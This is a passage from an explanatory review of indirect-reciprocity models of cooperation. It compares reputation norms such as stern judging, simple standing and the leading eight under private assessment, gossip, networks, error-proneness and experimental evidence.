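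Simple standing needs far more agreement than stern judging to be stable at the same benefit, although it produces more cooperation whenever agreement is incomplete. At b/c = 5, simple standing is stable only if h_G exceeds about 0.995, which takes a τ of about 1.5. Below that level of agreement, people who always help do better than those who follow the rule. Stern judging is instead threatened by people who always refuse. Stern judges need to know whom others like, so that helping is rewarded, whereas people who follow simple standing need to know whom others dislike, so that refusing is safe.

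Kawakatsu and colleagues also model gossip that is passed on with errors or deliberate bias. Spreading false information can help or harm cooperation, depending on whether it improves or worsens reputations and by how much.

### Judging the recipient as well as the donor

Observers may also reach agreement without talking, by revising their opinion of the recipient. Murase and Hilbe studied norms of this kind in populations where all information is public in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates* (2023). Yukari Jessica Tham and colleagues apply the idea to private opinions in *Indirect reciprocity with dual private assessment* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026).

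A rule called "recipient image scoring" worked especially well, according to Kobe University (2026), where Tham works. Observers using this rule regard people who receive help as good and those who are refused it as bad. Tham and colleagues found that this keeps disagreements from spreading.

This rule has much the same effect as peer gossip. Donors who help only the good reveal their opinion of the recipient each time they act, so an observer who follows recipient image scoring adopts that opinion. If Cleo has mistakenly come to think badly of Ben, she thinks well of him again as soon as she sees Ada help him. If observers judged only donors, Cleo would keep her bad opinion of Ben until she next saw him act as a donor.

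The same process can also spread a mistake. If Cleo is the first donor to meet Ben, she refuses him, and everyone who sees this now thinks badly of him. In a population of 100, the chance of this is only 1 in 99, but when it happens, the population agrees on a bad opinion of Ben that only Cleo had reason to hold. Tham warns that the same tendency could contribute to exclusion or bullying, if people treat somebody badly because others do.

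Tham and colleagues also used the supercomputer Fugaku to search more than a million combinations of rules. They found 61 norms that were evolutionarily stable and led to high cooperation, all of which included some form of judgment of both donor and recipient. This seems compatible with Murase and Hilbe's claim that their negative result for independent opinions also covers norms that revise the recipient's reputation. Their proof requires opinions to stay independent, whereas recipient image scoring makes one person's opinion a copy of another's, even if only one observer sees each act.

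The search shows only what such norms can do in a model, and Tham leaves the question of whether people form reputations this way to future empirical research. She and her colleagues also expect that gossip, public institutions and the judging of recipients may have evolved together, each removing some of the disagreement.

### Gossip that travels only between neighbours

In the model by Kawakatsu and colleagues, anyone can consult anyone. Two recent studies restrict gossip to people who are close in a network or in space, though neither uses the donation game.

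*Realistic gossip in Trust Game on networks* (2025) simulates a game in which one player entrusts resources to another, who may return some of the proceeds. Cooperators do badly when gossip spreads only through local interactions, because they cannot tell which partners are defectors. Realistic gossip raises total resources but is more likely to promote defection. Even when players can choose their partners by changing their links, payoffs can differ greatly between cooperators and defectors.

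In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) study computer programs that learn from rewards. Each agent forms opinions of the others it can see, on a scale from −1 to 1, then averages them with the opinions of all agents within a set distance. A distance of zero keeps opinions private, and an unlimited distance shares them with everyone. Wu and Silva tested this in a prisoner's dilemma played in randomly changing groups and in a game where agents harvest apples that stop growing back if too many are picked. The sharing distance affected cooperation in both games. In the harvesting game, sharing opinions increased rewards and made behaviour more peaceful and sustainable.

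These results support the idea that the reach of information matters, but they do not give a threshold like the one for stern judging. In Wu and Silva's model, rewards depend on the average of all agents' opinions, even if gossip is local, so an agent with a bad reputation in one neighbourhood and a good one elsewhere receives the same signal as an agent whom everyone regards as middling. How much gossip along fixed links would make stern judging or L4 stable on a graph is still an open question.

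### What one average misses

If people gossip only within their own camp, gossip may do nothing to bring the population together. When there are two hostile camps of equal size, gossip inside them changes nothing because members of each camp already agree about everybody. The averages are the same as for random opinions, h = h_G = 1/2, since only the half of the population in Cleo's camp shares her good opinion of Ben.

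The average still predicts payoffs correctly if everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. When Ada helps a friend, her own camp approves and the other camp disapproves. When she refuses to help a friend, her own camp disapproves and the other camp approves. Half the population thinks well of her either way, so she saves c by refusing, even though her friends all agree that she should have helped.

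When the camps are unequal, the condition for stern judging can hold on average but fail for the smaller camp. Suppose the division is 70 to 30, errors are negligible and b/c = 5. Then h is 0.58 and h_G is 0.64, which satisfies the condition. Members of the larger camp do gain by helping a friend, by 5 · (0.7 − 0.3) − 1 = 1. In the smaller camp, helping a friend pleases 30 per cent of the population and offends 70 per cent, for a net loss of 3, so its members would do best to help their enemies and refuse their friends.

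Links can also make cooperation stable when the average suggests it is not. Suppose the camps are equal in size and everyone still judges everyone, but a share w of each person's encounters are with members of their own camp. The population-wide h_G is still one half. But Ada's payoff depends on the opinions of the people she will meet, so her gain from helping a friend is b(2w − 1) − c. At b/c = 5, this gain is positive when w is above 0.6. This is consistent with the simulations by Santos and colleagues, in which stern judges in a network of communities cooperated with their neighbours but had a bad reputation elsewhere.

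An average over several communities can hide the opposite problem. For example, two communities of equal size could both follow stern judging at ε = 0.02 but never meet. In one, assessment is public, so h is 0.98 and h_G is 1. In the other, people judge separately, and both values are 0.5. Averaged over both communities, h is 0.74 and h_G is 0.83, well above the 0.60 needed at b/c = 5, but always refusing is still the best reply in the community without shared opinions.

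Two linked people without a common neighbour judge each other only by how they treat each other. If Ada and Ben are such a pair and Ben thinks well of himself, Ada gains b(1 − 2ε) − c by helping him even if she considers him bad, so she has a reason to break the action rule. This gain does not depend on how far the rest of the population agrees.

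## Whether the rules survive competing strategies

A norm that keeps most reputations good when everyone follows it can still die out if people who ignore it earn more. To test this, researchers usually let followers of a norm compete with people who always help and people who always refuse. When opinions are private, most of the leading eight lose to one or the other.

### How strategies spread

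In these models, people tend to copy others who earn more. Suppose Ada compares her average payoff with that of a randomly chosen person, Ben. She adopts his strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−s · (Ben's payoff − Ada's payoff)])

The strength of selection, s, determines how much payoffs affect copying. If s = 1, Ada copies Ben half the time when they earn the same, 73 per cent of the time when he earns 1 more, and 27 per cent of the time when he earns 1 less. Occasionally somebody adopts a strategy at random instead, so strategies that nobody uses can enter the population.

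If random switches are rare, a newcomer's strategy either takes over or disappears before the next newcomer arrives, so the whole population uses a single strategy most of the time. If the two strategies always earn the same, the newcomer's strategy takes over a population of N with probability 1/N, because each member's strategy is equally likely to end up as the only one. A higher probability means the newcomer's strategy has an advantage.

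### The leading eight against helpers and refusers

Hilbe and colleagues ran this contest separately for each of the leading eight, in a population of 50 with b = 5, c = 1 and s = 1. The donor and recipient always observed the act, and everyone else saw it with probability 0.9. Each observer mistook help for refusal, or refusal for help, with probability 0.05. If neither strategy has an advantage, a newcomer has a 0.02 chance of taking over.

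| Norm | Time norm prevails | Time everyone always helps | Time everyone always refuses | Chance that one helper displaces the norm | Chance that one follower displaces refusers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 30.0% | 4.3% | 65.8% | 0.097 | 0.043 |
| L2 | 89.1% | 0.3% | 10.6% | 0.002 | 0.017 |
| L3 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 99.4% | 0.098 | below 0.001 |
| L4 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.121 | below 0.001 |
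| L5 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 99.5% | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| L6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| L7 | 24.4% | 5.5% | 70.1% | 0.152 | 0.052 |
| L8 | 50.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% | below 0.001 | 0.020 |

Under L1 and L7, the population moves in a cycle. People who always help displace the norm's followers, refusers displace the helpers with probability 0.668, and the norm's followers eventually displace the refusers. In the long run, each step happens equally often, so the population spends the most time in the state that is hardest to leave. Under L1, for example, the norm's followers prevail 30% of the time and are displaced with probability 0.097, and the product of the two, about 0.029, is roughly the same for all three states. Refusers are the hardest to displace, so they prevail about two-thirds of the time.

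#### Why refusers are so hard to displace

Under L3 to L6, a bad donor becomes good by refusing a bad recipient, so refusers can earn good reputations by refusing one another. Hilbe and colleagues found that in a population with equal numbers of followers, helpers and refusers, followers of these four norms considered 31 to 50 per cent of refusers good.

The problem is worse for a lone follower of simple standing (L3) among refusers. If the follower considers a share g of them good, a refuser looks good after refusing someone the follower considers bad, or after an act that the follower mistakes for help. This gives

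g = 0.05 + 0.95 · (1 − g)

and g is about 0.51. The follower helps half the population and receives nothing in return. The same calculation gives about one half for L4, L5 and L6, one fifth for L1 and L2, and 5 per cent for L7. Followers of L1, L2 and L7 waste less help on refusers, so a few of them can gain a foothold.

In Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, L5 is hard to displace but almost never prevails. Each rival has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of displacing it, and a follower of L5 has hardly any chance of displacing refusers once they are in control.

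#### Consistent standing and its limits

L2 (consistent standing) is the only norm that prevails most of the time without leading its followers to refuse to help others. Under L2, a good donor who helps a bad recipient becomes bad, so people who always help lose their good reputation. When two bad people meet, the donor must help under L2 but refuse under stern judging. Hilbe and colleagues argue that L2 therefore encourages cooperation more strongly than stern judging.

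Even so, cooperation rarely exceeds 65 per cent when L2 is common. Errors do lasting damage because disagreements take time to disappear. Hilbe and colleagues calculated whether and how quickly an otherwise friendly population recovers from a single disagreement if nobody makes another error. The population always recovers under L1, L2, L3 and L5. The number of rounds this takes is proportional to N under L1 and L3, and grows as N log N under L2 and L5. In the competition above, about two people misperceive each act, so new disagreements arise long before old ones have disappeared.

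L8 prevails half the time but produces no cooperation. Its followers come to see everyone as bad and behave like refusers, so the two strategies replace each other by chance.

If the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c is too low, people who never help displace L1, L2 and L7, and if it is too high, people who always help displace them. Between these extremes, cooperation still typically stays below 70 per cent. L7 also needs some people to begin as good, because under L7 a bad donor can become good only by helping a good recipient. Hilbe and colleagues also found that L2 can lose to newcomers whose strategy differs from it in a single entry.

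The later paper *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* replaces good and bad with a graded score, and L1 and L7 do much better. Both prevail more than 80 per cent of the time against the same two rivals, as L2 does with or without graded scores. Graded scores reduce the effect of single errors, so followers can distinguish refusers from one another more reliably. L3 to L6 fail even with graded scores.

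### The range of benefits at which each norm is stable

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki tested whether each of the leading eight is stable, again against newcomers who always help or always refuse. They extended their goodness calculation to include people's opinions of themselves, because six of the norms also depend on the donor's standing. In their model, everyone observes every act, donors do the opposite of what they intend 3 per cent of the time, and the assessment error varies.

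| Norms | Verdict on a good donor who helps a bad recipient | Cooperation when assessment errors are rare | Stable against both rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, L3, L4, L7 | good | nearly always | b/c between about 1 and 2 |
| L2, L5 | bad | about 80% | over a wider range of b/c |
| L6 | bad | about half | never |
| L8 | bad | less than half | only when b/c is above roughly 5 to 10 |

The limits for L1, L3, L4 and L7 are the same as those found earlier for simple standing when everyone watches, and they follow from a short calculation. If there are no action errors and ε is small, followers of these norms help one another with probability 1 − 2ε, so each earns (1 − 2ε)(b − c). A newcomer who always helps has a good reputation with a share 1 − ε of the population and earns (1 − ε)b − c. The newcomer's advantage is

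(1 − ε)b − c − (1 − 2ε)(b − c) = ε(b − 2c)

A newcomer who always helps does so even in the 2ε of cases where a follower would refuse, which lowers its payoff by 2εc. It also receives help ε more often, which raises its payoff by εb. It therefore does better than followers if b is more than 2c, however small ε is. A newcomer who always refuses earns at most 3εb, which is close to nothing when errors are rare, so followers do better as long as b is at least slightly above c.

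Judging a good donor who helps a bad recipient therefore involves a trade-off. If observers excuse the help, disagreements about the recipient do not spread to the donor, and large populations reach paradise under L4 when errors are rare, but observers also excuse people who always help. Condemning the help lets observers detect people who help indiscriminately, but it also lets disagreements spread.

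L2 and L5 limit that spread because their followers also approve when a bad donor helps a bad recipient. So if they all regard a donor as bad, they all approve when that donor helps anyone. L6 and L8 lack this remedy. Followers of L6 cannot distinguish each other from refusers, and followers of L8 barely can.

These results agree with those of Hilbe and colleagues, who used a b/c of 5, which is above the upper limit for L1, L3, L4 and L7. In their simulations, helpers displaced each of these four norms far more often than in an even contest, but this was not the case for L2 or L5.

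#### Rivals with their own idea of good and bad

People who always help or always refuse need no opinions of others. Perret, Krellner and Han (2021), in *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity*, let newcomers use any rule for judging and acting that uses up to third-order information. Merging strategies that differ only in which label they call "good" left 258 to test against one another. Opinions are private, and the simulations use one observer per act.

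Without errors, 15 cooperative strategies are stable from all three starting reputations tested. All 15 approve of a good donor who helps, even if the recipient is bad. Four are stable whenever the benefit exceeds the cost, because their followers always end up refusing to help refusers. Seven require the benefit to be at least twice the cost, since their followers think well of refusers half the time. Followers of the last four hardly change their opinion of a refuser, so the benefit needed depends on the starting reputations. It must be more than twice the cost if half of opinions are good at the start, and more than ten times the cost if 90 per cent are.

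With errors, always refusing to help is the only stable strategy. Errors make followers of the 15 strategies help each other less, sometimes less than they help newcomers. This fits Murase and Hilbe's result that conditional help cannot be the single best reply when opinions are independent. Opinions are nearly independent when only one person sees each act.

It does not contradict Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, in whose model everyone sees each act and opinions about the same person are correlated. However, they tested the stability of six of the leading eight against only two kinds of newcomer, and they leave contests between the leading eight to future work.

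### Competition on a ring

The models so far let anyone meet anyone. Sasaki and colleagues had strategies compete on their ring of 400 people, where each person helps and copies only their k nearest neighbours. They varied k from 2 to 400 (in effect a complete graph) and b from 1 to 5, with c = 1. Each person always helps, always refuses, or helps only those they consider good under one of the four simple assessment rules. Action errors and assessment errors each have probability 0.01. Each simulation runs for 500 generations, and all reputations return to good at the start of each generation. After people have had the chance to copy a neighbour, 1 per cent switch strategy at random.

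Without reputations, the ring does not support cooperation at any k. The next table compares the rules when one observer judges for everybody and when everyone judges separately.

| Rule | Shared opinions | Private opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | full cooperation if b is large enough | full cooperation over a broad range |
| Stern judging | full cooperation if b is large enough | nearly full cooperation at high b and low k, otherwise none |
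| Image scoring | up to about 80%, at high b and middling k | little change |
| Shunning | at most 60% | at most 20% |

Image scoring does best when all three strategies coexist. Clusters of conditional helpers are replaced by clusters of unconditional helpers, which are replaced by refusers, which are replaced by conditional helpers again. This cycle lasts only at low and moderate k. In dense networks, cooperation under image scoring collapses.

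It is unclear how the number of neighbours, k, affects the benefit needed under shared opinions. Sasaki and colleagues write that this benefit rises as k falls under simple standing and stern judging, but they also write that sparse networks, where k is low, favour cooperation under both rules.

#### Why stern judging needs few neighbours and a high benefit

Sasaki and colleagues leave the case of few neighbours to future work, but their update rule suggests an explanation. People in their model always think well of themselves, so a recipient who follows stern judging approves of a donor who helps and disapproves of one who refuses, apart from errors. Once opinions have become random, the donor cannot count on this response from anyone else, because half of the others approve whatever the donor does.

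Suppose Ada helps Ben, one of her k neighbours. Only neighbours can help her, so Ben's approval raises the share of possible helpers who think well of her by 1/k. Her expected gain is about

b(1 − 2ε)/k − c

With b = 5, c = 1 and ε = 0.01, this gain is 1.45 for two neighbours, 0.23 for four and −0.39 for eight. With few neighbours and a high benefit, the recipient alone can make helping worthwhile, much as in direct reciprocity. But Ada gains just as much by helping a neighbour she considers bad. By this calculation, people who always help therefore do better than stern judges, and refusers can then exploit the helpers. This agrees with the cycles that Sasaki and colleagues observed for all four rules at k = 2.

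The fresh start in each generation also helps stern judging. The probability that two observers agree about a third person starts at 1, and its gap above one half shrinks by about 4 per cent with each act. Everyone acts as donor 50 times per generation, and over 50 acts the probability averages about 72 per cent, compared with 51 per cent over 1,000.

When Sasaki and colleagues ran generations of 1,000 acts per person, stern judging with private errors reached an intermediate level of cooperation at k = 2 and almost none at any higher k. They give the benefit as 15 in one place and 5 in another, so it is unclear from these runs how far a higher benefit could make up for more neighbours.

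#### Why simple standing does better here

Simple standing keeps full cooperation on Sasaki and colleagues' ring but almost never prevails in Hilbe and colleagues' population of 50. Several differences in design favour it on the ring. Sasaki and colleagues start with about a third of the population using each strategy, so followers of the rule do not have to displace refusers one at a time. About four people per generation switch strategy at random, which keeps reintroducing followers. Error rates are also lower on the ring, and people copy only their neighbours.

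Payoffs also have a stronger effect on the ring. Sasaki and colleagues add up payoffs over a whole generation, so a difference of 1 per act becomes 50, and people almost always copy a neighbour who does better. In their simulations, people who always help sometimes replace clusters of simple standing, but refusers do not. Cooperation therefore stays high, but this does not show that simple standing itself is stable.

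### When carelessness pays

People who follow the same norm may still differ in how often they make mistakes. Le and Baek (2025), in *Threshold behavior of a social norm in response to error proneness*, ask whether more error-prone people earn more. In their model, nearly everyone has the same assessment error probability ε, and a rare newcomer follows the same norm but has a higher error probability. If the newcomer earns more, others may copy its higher error rate.

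Under simple standing, the answer depends on whether ε is above a threshold. With r = c/b, this is

ε* = ¼ · [3 − 2r − √(1 + 4r − 4r²)]

Below ε*, careless newcomers earn less than everyone else. Above it, they earn more.

| b/c | r = c/b | Threshold ε* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.41 |

A careless person under simple standing mistakes many good people for bad ones and refuses to help them. This saves the cost of helping but damages the person's own reputation if others notice. Le and Baek's equations give the following results for an extreme newcomer who misjudges others with probability one half, when b = 2 and c = 1.

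| | Others err with ε = 0.02 | Others err with ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ordinary people that others consider good | 87.5% | 66.7% |
| Share of people who consider the newcomer good | 56% | 60% |
| Average payoff of ordinary people | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Average payoff of the newcomer | 0.62 | 0.70 |

When others rarely err, they help each other much more often than they help the newcomer, so the newcomer loses more than it saves by helping only half the time. When others err often, they can barely distinguish the newcomer from anyone else, and it still saves by helping less. Each successful wave of careless newcomers raises the common error rate further above the threshold, and Le and Baek expect that repeated invasions would eventually destroy the norm, even without an outside rival.

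Le and Baek derived the formula from the continuous model, in which opinions can take any value between 0 and 1, and it matched their simulations of 100 people with b/c = 2. The same model fails for staying (L7). It predicts that everyone ends up half good at any error rate, but in simulations with only good and bad opinions, everyone comes to consider everyone good if errors are rare. The approach therefore needs a separate check for each norm, and Le and Baek call for a more systematic analysis of third-order norms.

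Among the other simple rules, careless people earn the same as others under image scoring and stern judging, and less under shunning. *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness*, by the same researchers, compares all of the leading eight in a population of 100 people, each with a fixed error probability drawn evenly from 0 to one half. Judging (L8) penalised carelessness the most. Careful people under L8 consider most others bad and rarely help, while careless people mistakenly help more often and receive hardly any more in return. L8 thus resists carelessness, but with a low level of cooperation. Simple standing imposed no heavy penalty, which is consistent with the threshold of 0.15 for b/c = 2, since the average error probability was 0.25.

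### Acting on other people's opinions

A donor who disagrees with everyone else about the recipient loses reputation by following the norm correctly. In *Putting oneself in everybody's shoes* (2020), Krellner and Han propose "pleasing", in which donors consider what others think of the recipient instead of relying on their own opinion.

This can help under simple standing. In the earlier example, Ada refused Ben because she had a mistaken opinion of him. Since 98 people out of 100 liked Ben, only about four still thought well of her. If she had asked a few others first, she would have learned that they liked Ben, and she would have helped him and kept the approval of about 98 people.

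The gain is smaller under stern judging. Suppose 70 out of 100 people think well of Ben and no new errors occur. If a donor helps Ben, 70 people approve, and if the donor refuses, 30 approve. A donor who acts on a private opinion helps with probability 0.7, so 58 people approve on average. A donor who asks three people and follows the majority helps with probability 0.78, which raises the average to 61. Asking everyone raises it to 70.

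Krellner and Han found that pleasing made cooperation more stable and more frequent, even when donors consulted only a few people and gave up additional payoff to do so. They extended the analysis to a wider range of conditions in *Pleasing Enhances Indirect Reciprocity-Based Cooperation Under Private Assessment* (2022). Some of the leading eight still produced cooperation well above the baseline under private assessment, but pleasing strategies did better.

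Under stern judging, consulting others only lets donors put themselves on the more popular side. Unlike gossip, it does not remove the disagreement.

Donors also need to learn what others think, and to get honest answers. Someone who wants Ben to go without help could lie about his reputation. A donor who asks only one hostile camp may please that camp and offend everyone else.

### What people do in experiments

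Every norm in these contests except image scoring assumes that observers consider the recipient's reputation when they judge a donor. But Sasaki and colleagues cite evidence that only a fraction of people use information about the recipient. Hilbe and colleagues cite experiments in which some participants always refuse to help, some always help, and others use more complex strategies that take the recipient's reputation into account.

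Such a mixture need not mean that people are confused. *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity* (Gaudeul, Keser and Müller, 2019) shows mathematically that several strategies can coexist when people can see the recipient's past conduct as well as the donor's. Only two sets of equilibria with cooperation are stable, one with two strategies when the donor gives up little relative to what the recipient gains, and one with four when the donor gives up more. In both, some people must take the recipient's reputation into account, but not everyone has to.

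The least certain assumption is that people approve of a donor who refuses to help a bad recipient. Under each of the leading eight norms, people approve of this refusal if the donor was good. According to Rissho University's *Study examines how people view indirect reciprocation*, a team led by Hitoshi Yamamoto studied which norms people use and found, contrary to theoretical predictions, that participants neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved of such refusals.

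Partial approval of refusing bad recipients might be enough to keep most people in good standing, at least when opinions are shared. Suppose observers approve of such a refusal with probability a, and intended help fails with probability e. Extending the earlier calculation for image scoring and standing, the share of people in good standing settles at a/(a + e). With e = 0.05, this is 95 per cent if everyone approves (a = 1), 91 per cent if half do, and zero if nobody does, as under image scoring. When people judge separately, divided views of a refusal would add another source of disagreement.

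There is also experimental evidence that people align their opinions by talking. Hilbe and colleagues cite an experiment in which gossip strongly changed participants' beliefs and aligned their behaviour, even though they had all witnessed the same act. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki call for experiments on whether people think well of a good donor who helps somebody bad, the case on which L4 and stern judging differ.
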